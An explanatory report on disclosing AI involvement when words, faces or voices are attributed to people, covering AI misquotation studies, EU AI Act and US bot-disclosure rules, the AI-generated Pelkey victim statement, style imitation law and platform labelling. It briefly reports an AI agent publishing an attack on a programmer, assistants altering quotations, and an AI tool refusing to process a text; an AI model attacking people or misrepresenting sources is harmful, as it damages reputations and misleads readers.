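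A note on a support page would fail that test, while a plain sentence inside every comment might pass. The right lasts for 20 years after death, so it could still protect hooks, who died in 2021, but not Sagan, who died in 1996. Its main weakness is that it covers only false attribution of a "work". A whole column or interview qualifies, but the single sentence in Brockett's case is probably too short.

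### How often AI answers misquote people

The most direct measurement of how often AI assistants misquote their sources is a BBC study published in February 2025. The BBC gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity access to its website and asked them 100 questions about the news, and its journalists checked the answers. Of the quotations that the assistants attributed to BBC articles, 13% were altered or did not appear in the article. One of the altered quotations came from a statement by the family of the singer Liam Payne after his death.

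In October 2025 the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, published a larger study in which journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged about 3,000 AI answers in 14 languages. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and major accuracy problems, including invented details, in 20%. Those figures cover all kinds of error, so they do not show whether quotations had improved since February. AI companies have since replaced the models in both studies, and today's rates are probably lower.

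Language models can misquote people because they generate the words inside quotation marks the same way as the words outside them, by predicting what comes next, and nothing in that process ensures that the result matches a source. Ordinary software can compare a quotation with its supposed source letter by letter, but only if the system has the document and somebody has built in the check.

In February 2026, Ars Technica retracted a story and apologised for presenting AI-generated paraphrases as quotations from Scott Shambaugh, a programmer whom an AI agent had attacked in a blog post. The reporter, who was ill at the time, had wanted an AI tool to extract exact quotations from Shambaugh's own account. He said that the tool refused to process the text, so he pasted it into ChatGPT to find out why, and ended up with paraphrases that he mistook for Shambaugh's words. The site's rules already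 forbade publishing unlabelled AI-generated material, but the reporter did not realise that he was using any. Searching for the quotations in Shambaugh's post would have caught the mistake.

### Quotation, paraphrase, simulation and fiction

The Ars Technica quotations might have been acceptable as paraphrases, because readers don't expect a paraphrase to give a person's exact words. Whether attributed words are honest depends on what their form leads readers to believe.

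| Form | Example | What a reader believes | What makes it honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation | "Closing libraries is theft," said Brockett. | She said or wrote these words. | She did. |
| Paraphrase | Brockett opposes library closures. | She has expressed this view in some form. | She has, and the writer can say where. |
| Marked simulation | A chatbot answers as Brockett, under a notice. | Software is guessing what she might say. | Everyone who sees the words sees the notice. |
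| Fiction | In a comic novel, Brockett opens a library on the moon. | A writer made this up. | Readers can tell, and nothing in it passes for fact. |

A paraphrase can also misrepresent what someone said. After the murder of a Berlin judge in 1974, a television commentator accused the novelist Heinrich Böll of preparing the ground for terrorism and misquoted him as evidence. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled for Böll in 1980. It reasoned that a quotation is especially damaging because it makes speakers witnesses against themselves. It also held that anyone who interprets an ambiguous remark must make clear that they are interpreting it. An AI summary that turns "I sometimes wonder whether libraries will survive" into "Brockett predicts the end of libraries" breaks that rule, even though it doesn't invent a quotation.

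When AI simulates a person's words, readers need a clear notice that the person did not say them. In April 2023 the German magazine *Die Aktuelle* promised on its cover the first interview with Michael Schumacher, the racing driver, who has not appeared in public since a skiing accident in 2013 left him with a severe brain injury. The answers, including remarks about his health and family, came from the chatbot service Character.ai. The cover hinted at this by saying that the interview sounded deceptively real, but the article explained it only at the end. The publisher apologised and reportedly paid the family €200,000.

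Germany had seen a similar case before. In 1973 the Constitutional Court upheld an award of 15,000 marks to Princess Soraya, a former wife of the Shah of Iran, over an exclusive interview that a freelance journalist had invented. *Die Aktuelle* at least told readers the truth eventually, but by then they had bought the magazine and read the answers as Schumacher's. A large notice on the cover would have protected the buyers, but it would not have given the family any say over made-up remarks about his health.

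Permission and a notice together are a better basis for attributing AI-written words to someone. In October 2024 the Polish station OFF Radio Kraków broadcast an AI-made interview with the poet Wisława Szymborska, who had died in 2012. The station disclosed its use of AI, and the head of her foundation had agreed. Many listeners still objected, partly because the station had recently let human presenters go. Although the foundation could consent to the use of her name, it could not confirm that she would have given those answers.

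Simulated words can also be separated from the notice that they are simulated. If the fan who chatted with the imitation Brockett posts one line without the rest of the conversation, that line becomes an invented quotation, even though its wording hasn't changed.

Fiction has the most freedom to invent quotes because audiences don't expect a transcript. In 2018, a California appeals court ruled against the actress Olivia de Havilland in her suit over *Feud*, a television drama in which her character calls her sister a "bitch". The court reasoned that viewers know such dramas invent dialogue, and that the line was not far from the truth because de Havilland had publicly called her sister a "dragon lady". But fiction can still imply a factual claim. If a story shows Brockett confessing to plagiarism over dinner, readers will know that the author invented the dinner, but some may think the plagiarism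 was real.

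## When AI writes or acts for someone with their permission, who must be told?

When Hanne Brockett asks software to write for her, only the recipient can be misled, and the extent depends mostly on how much of the message she controlled. She might edit a draft, approve one unchanged, let an agent reply without reading anything herself, or let an avatar with her face and voice hold a conversation.

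### Drafts that a person edits or approves

Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that those people know they are dealing with AI. Brockett's letter to her translator falls outside this rule because the translator is corresponding with Brockett, not the software. The European Commission gives the similar example of customer service staff who use AI to help write to customers. If a service mixes AI-written and human replies, the Commission's guidelines call for disclosure on the AI-written ones, except those that people have "properly reviewed and sent".

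Under this rule, it doesn't matter whether Brockett changes two lines of the draft or none, as long as she reviews it properly. The translator might still find out that AI wrote the draft. An August 2026 article under Techdirt's *deepfakes* tag described the watermark that Anthropic puts in Claude's text. Heavy editing would weaken such a watermark, but light editing might not.

The best argument for leaving such letters unlabelled is that people have long used ghostwriters. Aides draft ministers' speeches, and law clerks draft many American judges' opinions. Few people would call a minister dishonest for reading out an aide's words, because listeners want to know what the minister is committing to. On this view, a signature means the signer takes responsibility for the text, and who or what wrote it is a private matter.

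People who sign text drafted with AI can face consequences for its errors. In 2024 Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies misinformation, signed an expert declaration defending Minnesota's election deepfake law against Christopher Kohls's lawsuit. The declaration cited two articles that did not exist. Hancock had used GPT-4o to help draft it and missed the errors. In January 2025 the judge excluded the declaration because he had sworn to it without checking it, though she did not fault him for using AI.

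Some messages matter to the recipient because the signer wrote them. In February 2023, after a shooting at Michigan State University, an office at Vanderbilt University's Peabody College emailed its students about looking after one another. A line at the bottom disclosed that the text was a paraphrase from ChatGPT. Students were angry, and an associate dean apologised. The disclosure was honest, but it could not make up for the lack of the personal thought students had wanted.

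Even a handwritten signature can matter to the recipient. In 2004 Donald Rumsfeld, then US defence secretary, admitted that a machine had signed his condolence letters to the families of soldiers killed in action. Some families felt slighted, even though he said he had written and approved the letters and clearly took responsibility for them. He promised to sign each one by hand.

An employer reads a reference for the referee's own judgement, and the choice between "competent" and "outstanding" is part of the evidence. If Brockett gives a chatbot her translator's CV and signs the praise it generates, the employer gets praise based on the CV rather than Brockett's own judgement. Lawyers routinely draft witness statements, which is acceptable because the facts come from the witness. If software adds details that the witness does not remember, the statement is false even if the witness signs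 it.

A sensible rule would require disclosure when the recipient relies on the signer's own effort, memory or judgement and the software has supplied it. Using AI to correct the grammar of a reference would not need to be disclosed. A broader rule, requiring people to mention any AI help a recipient might care about, would cover almost everything. It would also burden honest people most, since experiments have found that admitting to AI use can reduce trust. Even the narrower rule is awkward for a condolence letter, because a bereaved friend would probably prefer two clumsy sentences from Brockett to a graceful page with an AI disclosure.

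### When review becomes a formality

The Commission warns companies not to avoid disclosure just because a person could step in or review a message. It is harder to say when actual review is enough.

Suppose Brockett's software drafts 200 replies to readers, each about 100 words long, and she approves them all in five minutes. Reading 20,000 words at an ordinary pace takes about 80 minutes, so she cannot have read most of them. Her approval does little more than let the software send the replies, and the readers are in much the same position as if an AI agent had answered them.

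Time spent is only a rough guide, because people can read a fluent draft and agree to it without thinking. A better test is whether Brockett could tell a recipient the next day what she had promised and why. The guidelines' standard for published articles would be excessive for a one-line thank-you note, but it seems right for a reply that accepts a contract or gives advice.

Article 50(1) places the legal duty on the provider. The provider usually can't tell how carefully Brockett reads each message, but it can see whether she opened it, and it could treat any she never opened as the agent's own.

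### Agents that reply unread

Brockett's agent turned down the festival's invitation without showing her the message. The Commission's guidelines directly cover this kind of work, along with making bookings, negotiating contracts and buying things. If a provider cannot predict whether its agent will deal with a human, it must design the agent so that, wherever such contact is reasonably likely, it discloses that it is AI and whom it acts for. The duty falls on providers, so it still applies when someone uses the agent privately.

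Under the guidelines, the notice must come no later than the first interaction. One of the Commission's examples is an email with an AI label at the top. A notice in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is a watermark that the recipient cannot see. A vague word such as "assistant" also fails, so the festival should not receive an email signed "Hanne Brockett's assistant", which could mean a human secretary. Agents must also identify themselves when anyone asks what they are or seems confused about it.

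Providers can skip the notice where it is obvious that the other party is AI, but the Commission limits this exception to cases with almost no doubt. An email is not obviously from a chatbot just because people know chatbots exist. Ordinary out-of-office replies need no notice, because they don't use AI.

The festival's organisers would learn most from a disclosure like "Hanne Brockett's AI agent sent this message on her behalf. She has not read it." The second sentence goes further than the guidelines, but it would prompt them to check with her if the invitation mattered.

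The duty to name the principal would have helped Scott Shambaugh after an AI agent attacked him online, but an agent can easily give a false name. The Commission suggests using verifiable credentials where feasible, such as those in the EU's digital identity wallets, which can store proof of an agent's identity and authority.

People also have good reasons to withhold their names. A human secretary can phone a clinic to ask about a treatment without saying who wants it, but an AI agent that always names its principal cannot. The legal basis for the duty is also less secure than the rest of Article 50(1). The Act's text requires only that people know they are interacting with an AI system, and the Commission interpreted this in its guidelines to include disclosing the principal. The guidelines are not binding, so the EU's Court of Justice could read the article more narrowly.

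Disclosing that an agent is AI does not release the principal from what the agent agrees to. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate Jake Moffatt after its chatbot misinformed him about the airline's discount for bereaved passengers. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Brockett would similarly struggle to disown her agent's reply because the email carried an AI label.

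### Authorised avatars

An avatar can deliver a script approved by the person it represents. In December 2023, the party of Imran Khan, Pakistan's jailed former prime minister, played a four-minute speech in a clone of his voice at an online rally. Khan had passed notes for it through his lawyers, and a caption labeled the voice as AI. His supporters could reasonably treat the speech as his message, although others chose some of the wording.

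A live avatar speaks words that the person it represents has not seen. In June 2025 the Swedish payments company Klarna opened a phone line where customers could talk to an AI version of its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski. Under the EU rules now in force, the provider of such a service must make sure callers know they are talking to AI, and the company using the cloned voice must label it as a deepfake. One clear announcement at the start of the call could probably meet both duties.

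A caller who hears the announcement knows that Siemiatkowski is not on the line, but not whether he would stand by the answers. This is a bigger problem for an avatar than for Brockett's email agent, because her instructions covered only invitations, while a conversation can turn to any subject. If a live avatar of Brockett were asked at the festival whether she would write a sequel, the audience would need to know whether the answer came from her notes or was a guess. A notice could say that the avatar draws on her published interviews and cannot make promises for her.

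Failing to disclose AI use can cause problems even when the words are the person's own. In March 2025 Jerome Dewald, who was representing himself in an employment dispute, got permission to play a video of his argument to a New York appeals court. The speaker in the video was a younger man whom Dewald had generated with AI. One of the judges, who had expected to see a real person, stopped the video within seconds and complained that Dewald had not told her it used AI.

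### Bot disclosure in the United States

American law on bots is narrower, and much of it concerns commerce. In May 2018 Google demonstrated Duplex, a voice system that phoned a hair salon to book an appointment "for a client" and said "um" during the call. The salon employee learned that the caller was acting for someone else, but not that it was software. After criticism, Google promised that Duplex would identify itself.

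California passed its bot law that September, and it took effect in July 2019. It forbids using a bot to communicate online with someone in California, with intent to mislead them about its artificial identity, in order to deceive them into a purchase or sale or to influence their vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. The law defines a bot as an account whose actions are all or almost all automated. It would not cover Brockett's email, both because she also uses the mailbox herself and because she was neither selling anything nor seeking a vote.

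Newer state laws mostly drop the requirement of intent, but they apply only to particular kinds of business. Utah's 2024 law, which the state narrowed in 2025, requires companies that use generative AI with consumers to disclose it when a consumer clearly asks. In high-risk interactions, members of licensed professions, such as doctors, must disclose it without being asked. Since 2025, Maine has required businesses to tell consumers about a chatbot that a reasonable person could mistake for a human. New York and California have rules for companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance. New York requires operators to remind users at least every three hours of continuous use that they are not talking to a human.

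These laws are designed for companies talking to their own customers, where it is obvious whom the bot represents, so none of them requires the bot to say. They fit personal agents badly. For example, a festival organiser in Utah who received Brockett's email would have no right to know that software had written it, even if they asked.

### The statement written for Chris Pelkey

A dead person cannot agree to a statement or correct it. Gabriel Horcasitas shot Chris Pelkey, a 37-year-old US Army veteran, at a red light in Arizona in November 2021, after Pelkey got out of his truck and walked towards Horcasitas's car. A jury convicted Horcasitas of manslaughter. At the sentencing hearing on 1 May 2025, ten people spoke in support of Pelkey, and then his family played a video in which an AI-generated Pelkey addressed the court.

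Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, wrote the script, and she made the video with her husband and a friend. She tried to keep her own feelings out of the script and gave Pelkey lines "that would never come out of my mouth" (ABA Journal, *Likeness of man killed in road-rage incident gives impact statement at sentencing*). The avatar told Horcasitas that in another life they could have been friends, and that he believed in forgiveness. Wales told Gault (2026, *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*) that she had meant to sway the judge.

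The court knew the video was synthetic. OPB's *After an Arizona man was shot, an AI video of him addresses* (2025) reported that the avatar began by introducing itself as "a version of Chris Pelkey recreated through AI". That introduction explained the face and voice but not who had written the words. Judge Todd Lang seems to have understood that the words came from the family, because he told the family they had let Pelkey speak from his heart "as you saw it", according to The Copper Courier. But he also said "I loved that AI", called the message genuine and took its "obvious forgiveness" as a sign of Pelkey's character. He then sentenced Horcasitas to 10.5 years, the longest term available and more than prosecutors had requested.

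Horcasitas appealed. The state and the family replied that the video was clearly credited as Wales's work and no different from other videos shown at such hearings, according to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026). The state also argued that the script was reliable because Wales and Pelkey had been close, and because it matched a statement that Pelkey had written and his brother had read to the court.

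On 30 September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the manslaughter conviction but threw out the sentence. Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026) quotes the judges as saying that the video "erases the interpretive distance" between what the family believed and the voice of the victim, Pelkey. The avatar had also called the video a true representation of who Pelkey was, and the judges wrote of this claim, "No disclaimer could cure that error." They did not object to the real footage of Pelkey in the same video.

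Pelkey's avatar spoke of forgiveness, yet the judge imposed the maximum sentence. The appeal judges had no doubt that the video influenced the sentence, but conceded that the record did not show exactly how. Perhaps seeing Pelkey speak made his death weigh more heavily, whatever he was saying. Horcasitas also had to show fundamental error, a high bar, because his lawyers had not objected at the hearing. Balls and Strikes, a legal commentary site, reported that the defence had received no notice of the video, which may explain why his lawyers did not object.

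Soon after the hearing, the law professor Paul Cassell defended such videos in *Should a Killer's Victim Be Able to "Speak" at a Sentencing* (2025). He argued that victim statements exist to give the judge a glimpse of the life that was lost, and that an AI video is not very different from the technology families already use. Pelkey's family had shown a slideshow of photographs at the same hearing. But a photograph records something that happened, whereas the avatar announced a decision to forgive that Pelkey never had the chance to make. Some states give relatives rights over a dead person's likeness, but those rights are not evidence of what the person would have said.

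Wales told Gault that she is ready to read the same script aloud at the new sentencing, before the same judge. "Chris's sentiment does not change," she said. "The delivery method will." Lang would then hear a sister describe what she believes about her brother, and he could weigh it as he would any other relative's statement.

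## Does imitating a person's style call for disclosure?

The writer who has an AI system produce a ghost story in Hanne Brockett's style does not speak for her, because he publishes it under his own name and attributes nothing to her. Brockett may still feel that he has taken something of hers, and readers may care that software wrote the story, but the law does little to help either.

### Why copyright does not cover style

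Copyright covers particular words, images or sounds, but not the ideas and methods behind them. The writer would infringe Brockett's copyright if he copied a page of her novel, but not if he borrowed her short sentences and her habit of letting ghosts narrate. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 1* (2024) adds that an artist's style is usually hard to define separately from a particular work, so the scope of a right in style would also be hard to define.

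The boundary is less clear in practice. In 1987 a federal court in New York ruled against Columbia Pictures over a film poster that resembled Saul Steinberg's New Yorker cover of the world as seen from Manhattan. Columbia had imitated his sketchy style, but it had also copied details of his buildings. The legal scholar Benjamin Sobel argues that copyright already sometimes covers part of what people call style. Imitations can also borrow characters and plot along with a way of writing. The Authors Guild, for example, complained to the Copyright Office that someone had used AI to write the two missing books of George R.R. Martin's fantasy series *A Song of Ice and Fire*.

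Apart from any disclosure duty, the Copyright Office notes that training an AI system on an artist's works so that it can imitate the artist's style may sometimes support an infringement claim.

### When a style points to a person

An imitation becomes a claim about identity when the audience would take it for the person's own work or performance. Voices are the clearest example, which is why Bette Midler and Tom Waits could sue over hired imitators. In April 2023 an anonymous producer released "Heart on My Sleeve", a song that used AI versions of Drake's and The Weeknd's voices. If he had sung it in his own voice, it would have been an ordinary imitation of their style.

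An act can also identify someone. Robert Burck performs in Times Square as the Naked Cowboy, wearing a hat, boots and underpants, and in 2008 he sued the maker of M&M's over an advert that showed a sweet dressed the same way. A federal judge held that New York's Civil Rights Law did not protect a style of performance, but let Burck's false endorsement claim continue because viewers might think he had approved the advert.

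Names and signatures point to a person more directly than style does. If an image generator adds something like an artist's signature to a picture, the picture appears to be the artist's own. Selling imitative prints under the artist's name gives the same impression. Even without a sale, imitations can become linked to an artist's name online. One artist told the Copyright Office that in November 2023 the top Google result for the American painter Kelly McKernan was an AI imitation of McKernan's work.

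Adobe, which makes design software, has proposed a federal law that would let artists sue people who intentionally use AI to imitate their style for commercial gain. The Copyright Office decided not to recommend a right in style. It reasoned that laws on deception and publicity rights may already cover the worst cases, and said it might reconsider if those laws prove inadequate.

### The Commission's music example

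The European Commission takes a broader view of music. Its examples of artistic deepfakes include AI-generated music "resembling the individual style of existing artists", in any genre. Companies and professionals who publish such music need only make the lighter disclosure required for art and satire, so a line in the track's description might be enough.

The example is surprising because a deepfake must resemble a person, object, place, entity or event, and a style is none of these. The Commission does not explain its reasoning, but it counts a person's performances as part of the person, so a recording that sounds like a band playing could resemble the band. It also accepts subjects that could plausibly exist, so any AI recording that listeners would take for human musicians might qualify, whether or not it imitated anyone in particular.

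The same reasoning could apply to some paintings. The Commission counts artworks as objects, and it treats content as inauthentic if people would be mistaken about how it was made. An AI image that viewers would take for a photograph of a real oil painting could therefore be a deepfake. Fantasy art is harder to classify. The Commission lists dragons among the subjects too unrealistic to count. Greg Rutkowski, a Polish painter whose style many people have imitated with AI, specialises in dragons. But the Commission excludes unrealistic subjects only when they have no potential to mislead, and viewers could wrongly think Rutkowski had painted the dragon.

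Under the AI Act, a song in a singer's style may need a label, but a ghost story in Brockett's style does not, because the deepfake rule does not cover text and the rule on published text does not cover fantasy fiction. This difference comes from the Act's wording and is hard to defend on other grounds, since readers may care as much as listeners whether a person made the work. Even the song's label would show only that AI was involved, without naming the singer.

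### The dispute over artists' names

In January 2023 the cartoonist Sarah Andersen and other artists sued the companies behind several image generators. The case, Andersen v. Stability AI, is mostly about copying pictures to train the models, but part of it concerns the use of artists' names. According to The Fashion Law's *Snapshot*, Midjourney's chief executive had posted a list of 4,700 artists on the chat platform Discord. The artists say the list advertised whose styles the product could reproduce, and that Midjourney's showcase site displayed users' images with the artists' names in them.

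Judge William Orrick dismissed the artists' right of publicity claims against Midjourney in October 2023, so the artists turned to false endorsement. The companies replied that naming artists as possible prompts involved "no explicit claim or representation" of endorsement, The Fashion Law's *Artists v. AI* reported. In August 2024 Orrick let the claim continue because a reasonable consumer might think the artists endorsed the product, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb (2024). At that stage he had to assume the artists' allegations were true.

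He also let them pursue a claim over trade dress, the distinctive look by which buyers recognize who made a product, such as the shape of a Coca-Cola bottle. The *Joint Case Management Statement* (2026), filed in January, includes the question of whether Midjourney misappropriated the artists' trade dress by imitating their distinctive styles. If the artists won on that point, they would have something close to a right in style, at least where buyers associate a look with one artist.

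Orrick has twice postponed the hearing at which he could decide claims without a trial, both times at the artists' request. He moved it from November 2026 to February 2027, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog on AI lawsuits, and then to 29 September 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). In January the artists told the court that they were struggling to find a machine learning expert willing to testify.

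### Consent, credit and free imitation

Artists who want control over imitation point to its speed and scale, since a human imitator needs years of practice and can produce only a limited amount of work. Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026), in *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in*, argue that asking artists for consent only at training gives them too little control, because a single yes covers every later use of the model. They propose checking consent when somebody requests an output. The system would assume that artists had refused unless they had opted in, and would then check the request against their conditions. For example, an illustrator might allow imitations for teaching but not for advertising.

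Hutiri and colleagues work at Sony AI, whose parent company owns large music catalogues and could profit from such licences, but their proposal is more precise than a general demand for consent. It would work best when a user names the artist. A user who asks for "melancholy ghost stories in short sentences" gives the system no name to check, and Hutiri and colleagues admit that style is difficult to define. It can also be unclear whose consent counts. The many pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli that people posted on social media in 2025, for example, imitated the work of many animators.

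The case for free imitation is that artists have always learned by imitating others. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, give the example of V.S. Naipaul, a Nobel laureate in literature who tried to write like P.G. Wodehouse as a young man. Google and the Electronic Frontier Foundation both told the Copyright Office that style should stay free for later creators to build on. Chakrabarty and Dhillon reply that AI removes the apprenticeship through which imitators usually develop their own voice, and that cheap imitations could flood the market.

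That reply is a good reason to worry about writers' incomes but a weaker reason for disclosure, because a thousand honestly labelled ghost stories would still compete with Brockett's.

Requiring credit could make things worse for the artist. The artists suing Midjourney object to the use of their names. A rule requiring "in the style of Hanne Brockett" on every imitation would attach her name to stories she had never seen, and readers might think she had approved them. The law professor Pamela Samuelson warned the Copyright Office that prompts can link artists' names with far more work by others than the artists made themselves. Some developers now refuse prompts that name living artists, which avoids the problem but also prevents honest credit.

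### Can readers tell?

Much of this matters more if the imitations are good. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes to imitate 50 award-winning authors, including Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie, in passages of up to 450 words. The researchers gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same instructions, with 20 excerpts from the author's work and a description of the style. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o, training it further on the complete works of each of 30 living authors.

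Readers then compared pairs of passages, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. They chose the better written passage or, with the author's original in front of them, the one closer to the author's style. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated members of the public made 10,920 judgments. In the table, numbers above 1 mean readers favoured the AI passage, and numbers below 1 the human one.

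| AI system | Readers | Closer to the author's style (odds ratio) | Better written (odds ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and excerpts only | Trained writers | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Instructions and excerpts only | General readers | 1.06 | 1.82 |
| Fine-tuned on the author's works | Trained writers | 8.16 | 1.87 |
| Fine-tuned on the author's works | General readers | 16.65 | 5.42 |

After the models were fine-tuned, trained writers had an estimated 74% chance of picking the AI passage as closer in style, and general readers had an 80% chance. Pangram, a tool for detecting AI text, caught 97% of the passages from the ordinary models but only 3% of those from the fine-tuned ones. Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81 per author.

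The models are now old, and current ones probably imitate better. But readers chose between two imitations, and nobody asked them whether the famous author had written either. The human imitators were students and recent graduates, so the results do not show that AI writes in Atwood's style better than she does.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon used the same design with 131 general readers and interviewed 21 of the writers after telling them which passages came from AI. One writer, who had imitated Roxane Gay, was left with "doubts about my own grasp over language". Another thought publishers should disclose AI authorship because readers expect "another mind at work on the other side of this book".

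Porter and Machery (2024) came closer to testing deception. They gave 1,634 people poems by one of ten famous poets, mixed with ChatGPT's imitations of that poet. Readers told the two apart 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, and rated the AI poems higher for rhythm and beauty (*Is This Book AI-Generated?*, 2026). A New York Times quiz in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred AI passages is less relevant, because the newspaper had asked the AI to write in "its own voice" (blog post *AI or Humans?*, 2026).

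People often assume that a person made the work they like if it has no label. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed an online test in which 11,123 people judged 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-generated. Whatever their opinion of AI art, between a third and two fifths of participants chose as their favourite an AI picture they believed a human had made.

Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that developers could block imitations of individual authors, except parodies, or that courts could excuse training on copyrighted books only if the output carries a prominent AI disclosure. They acknowledge that their blind test cannot show whether disclosure would reduce demand, and that readers might buy a cheap AI book anyway.

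### One ghost story, published three ways

Suppose the writer publishes his AI-written ghost story without mentioning Brockett. Chakrabarty and colleagues mention a real case of a fantasy author whose published novel accidentally included a prompt asking AI to copy another writer's style. Readers who assume the writer wrote the ghost story himself are wrong, and a note that AI wrote it would correct them. The note might do little to lower their opinion of the story. *Know Your Author* (2026) gave about 250 people short stories labelled as human, labelled as AI or unlabelled, and found no reliable difference in their ratings, although a study of that size could miss a modest one. Brockett's reputation plays no part in the sale, so a line crediting her would be a courtesy.

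If someone publishes an AI-written story with "in the style of Hanne Brockett" on the cover, her name helps to sell it. The line is true, and few readers would think she had written the story unless her name were much larger than the other words. Some might still think that she had approved it or that a human admirer had written it. "Written by AI in the style of Hanne Brockett, who had no part in it" would correct both mistakes, but she would still have no say in the use of her name. In New York, her claim might depend on whether a court saw the line as an accurate description of the story or as a use of her name for trade.

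If he publishes the story as Brockett's own, it becomes attributed content. In August 2023 Jane Friedman, who writes about the publishing industry, found several books under her name on Amazon that she had not written and believed were AI-generated. Anyone who bought them for her advice was deceived, and bad advice would have hurt her reputation. An "AI-generated" label would not fix this, because readers would conclude that Friedman had used AI. The same label on the ghost story would suggest that Brockett lets software write her books. He could justify using Brockett's name only if she agreed, and readers would still need to know that she had not written the story.

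## What do platforms and AI developers require, and do they enforce it?

For most people whose name, face or voice appears in AI output, a platform's complaint form is the quickest remedy, and often the only one they can afford. When Jane Friedman reported fake books sold under her name on Amazon, the company asked whether she had registered her name as a trademark. She had not, and it closed the case. Amazon removed the books only after she complained in public.

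Companies also decide most of what audiences learn about how content was made. *The Indicator Guide to AI labels* (Mantzarlis, 2025) describes a "grand bargain" with regulators, under which developers may build general-purpose AI fairly freely if they help people recognise synthetic content. This bargain serves audiences, but companies differ much more on whether anyone must ask the person depicted.

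### What EU law expects of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act puts its heaviest duties on services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Articles 34 and 35 require these services to assess the "systemic risks" they create, for example to elections, public security and fundamental rights, and to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks. The measures to consider under Article 35(1)(k) include using "prominent markings" to distinguish images, audio and video that resemble real people or events and falsely appear authentic, and giving users an easy way to declare such content.

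The European Commission's 2024 guidelines on elections recommend clear labels that stay on when people reshare a post, but a platform does not break the law merely by choosing a different measure. Instagram, TikTok and YouTube have also committed, under the EU's Code of Conduct on Disinformation, to warn users about manipulative AI content and actively look for it. X, then called Twitter, left the earlier version of that code in 2023.

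The Digital Services Act covers some content that the AI Act does not, including fakes made with ordinary editing software, and it applies regardless of who posted them. A fan who posts a realistic fake of Hanne Brockett for fun has no labelling duty under the AI Act, but the platform still has to deal with the risk that such fakes create. Platforms must also enforce their own terms, so regulators can hold a company to the labelling rules it writes for its users.

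So far regulators have acted on related problems. In December 2025 the European Commission issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against X, partly because X sold "verified" checkmarks without properly checking who was behind the accounts, which makes impersonation easier.

### Four platforms' labelling rules

*Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) compares the rules of four large platforms as of early August 2026. C2PA, which appears in the table, is an industry standard for signed metadata that records how a file was made.

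| Platform | What users must label | How the platform detects AI content | Where its labels appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | Photorealistic video and realistic-sounding audio, but not images | Signals from Meta's own AI tools and industry-standard marks | Some on the post, some only in its description |
| TikTok | Realistic scenes or people that AI generated or significantly edited | Signals from its own AI effects and C2PA metadata | On the post |
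| X | Nothing | Not disclosed | On the post |
| YouTube | Photorealistic content that AI generated or meaningfully altered | Signals from its own AI tools, C2PA metadata and an internal detection system | Some on the post, some only in its description |

The comedian who made the video of Brockett awarding herself a prize would have to label it on Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, whether or not he earns a living from comedy. On X, labeling would be optional, but X prohibits several kinds of deceptive synthetic media and could still remove a harmful fake. Instagram would not require a label on a still picture of Brockett holding the trophy.

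A label in the description hardly counts as prominent, because a viewer has to tap once or twice to find it. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that 60% of Instagram's labels and 82% of YouTube's were directly visible. TikTok and Instagram show whether the creator or the platform added the label.

### Tools for the person depicted

YouTube has gone furthest in helping people find imitations of themselves. In October 2025 it began offering likeness detection to creators in its partner programme, which shares advertising income. The tool scans uploads for a creator's face, much as YouTube's Content ID system scans for copyrighted music, and shows the creator possible matches. To enrol, creators have to give YouTube a government ID and a short video selfie, Biometric Update reported, so they must share a scan of their face to check for its misuse. At launch the tool did not look for cloned voices,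 so it would have missed an upload of the bookshop's advert.

To seek removal of a matched video, the creator has to file a request through the privacy process that YouTube opened for AI imitations in 2024, which people outside the partner programme can also use. YouTube considers whether viewers can identify the person, how realistic the content is, whether it is parody or satire, whether it shows a public figure committing a crime or endorsing a product, and whether the uploader disclosed the use of AI. Disclosure helps the uploader but does not decide the outcome. Brockett would have a good chance of removing a video that used her face to sell loyalty cards, whether or not it was labelled, but a poor chance against the comedian.

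TikTok's community guidelines, as revised in September 2025, ban AI-made likenesses of private adults without their permission, on the grounds that some content does harm even with a label. Public figures get narrower protection, for instance against fake endorsements.

In September 2025 Spotify announced that it would allow a track to imitate another artist's voice only if that artist had authorised it. The rule covers AI clones and human impressions, but not a singer imitating someone's songwriting in their own voice. Spotify also gave artists a clearer way to complain, and backed an industry standard that lets musicians state in the credits whether AI produced the vocals, the instruments or the mixing. These credits are voluntary, and Spotify promised not to demote tracks for having them. A singer who discloses a cloned voice in the credits still needs the other artist's permission.

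Most of these tools depend on the named person noticing the problem. Brockett might search for her own name every week, but a school principal whose voice someone has cloned probably doesn't.

### Do the labels appear?

Rijsbosch and colleagues ran two tests of how the four platforms apply labels. In the first, they looked at what people see. At the end of August 2026 they used new accounts to search each platform for 20 keywords, which produced 10,722 posts. Fifteen keywords concerned subjects that can involve systemic risks, such as "war", "migrants" and "politician", and five concerned AI itself, such as "deepfake" and "madewithai". Three of the researchers then examined 500 of the posts, 125 from each platform, and judged from the viewpoint of someone with little digital experience which ones met the Commission's four conditions for a deepfake.

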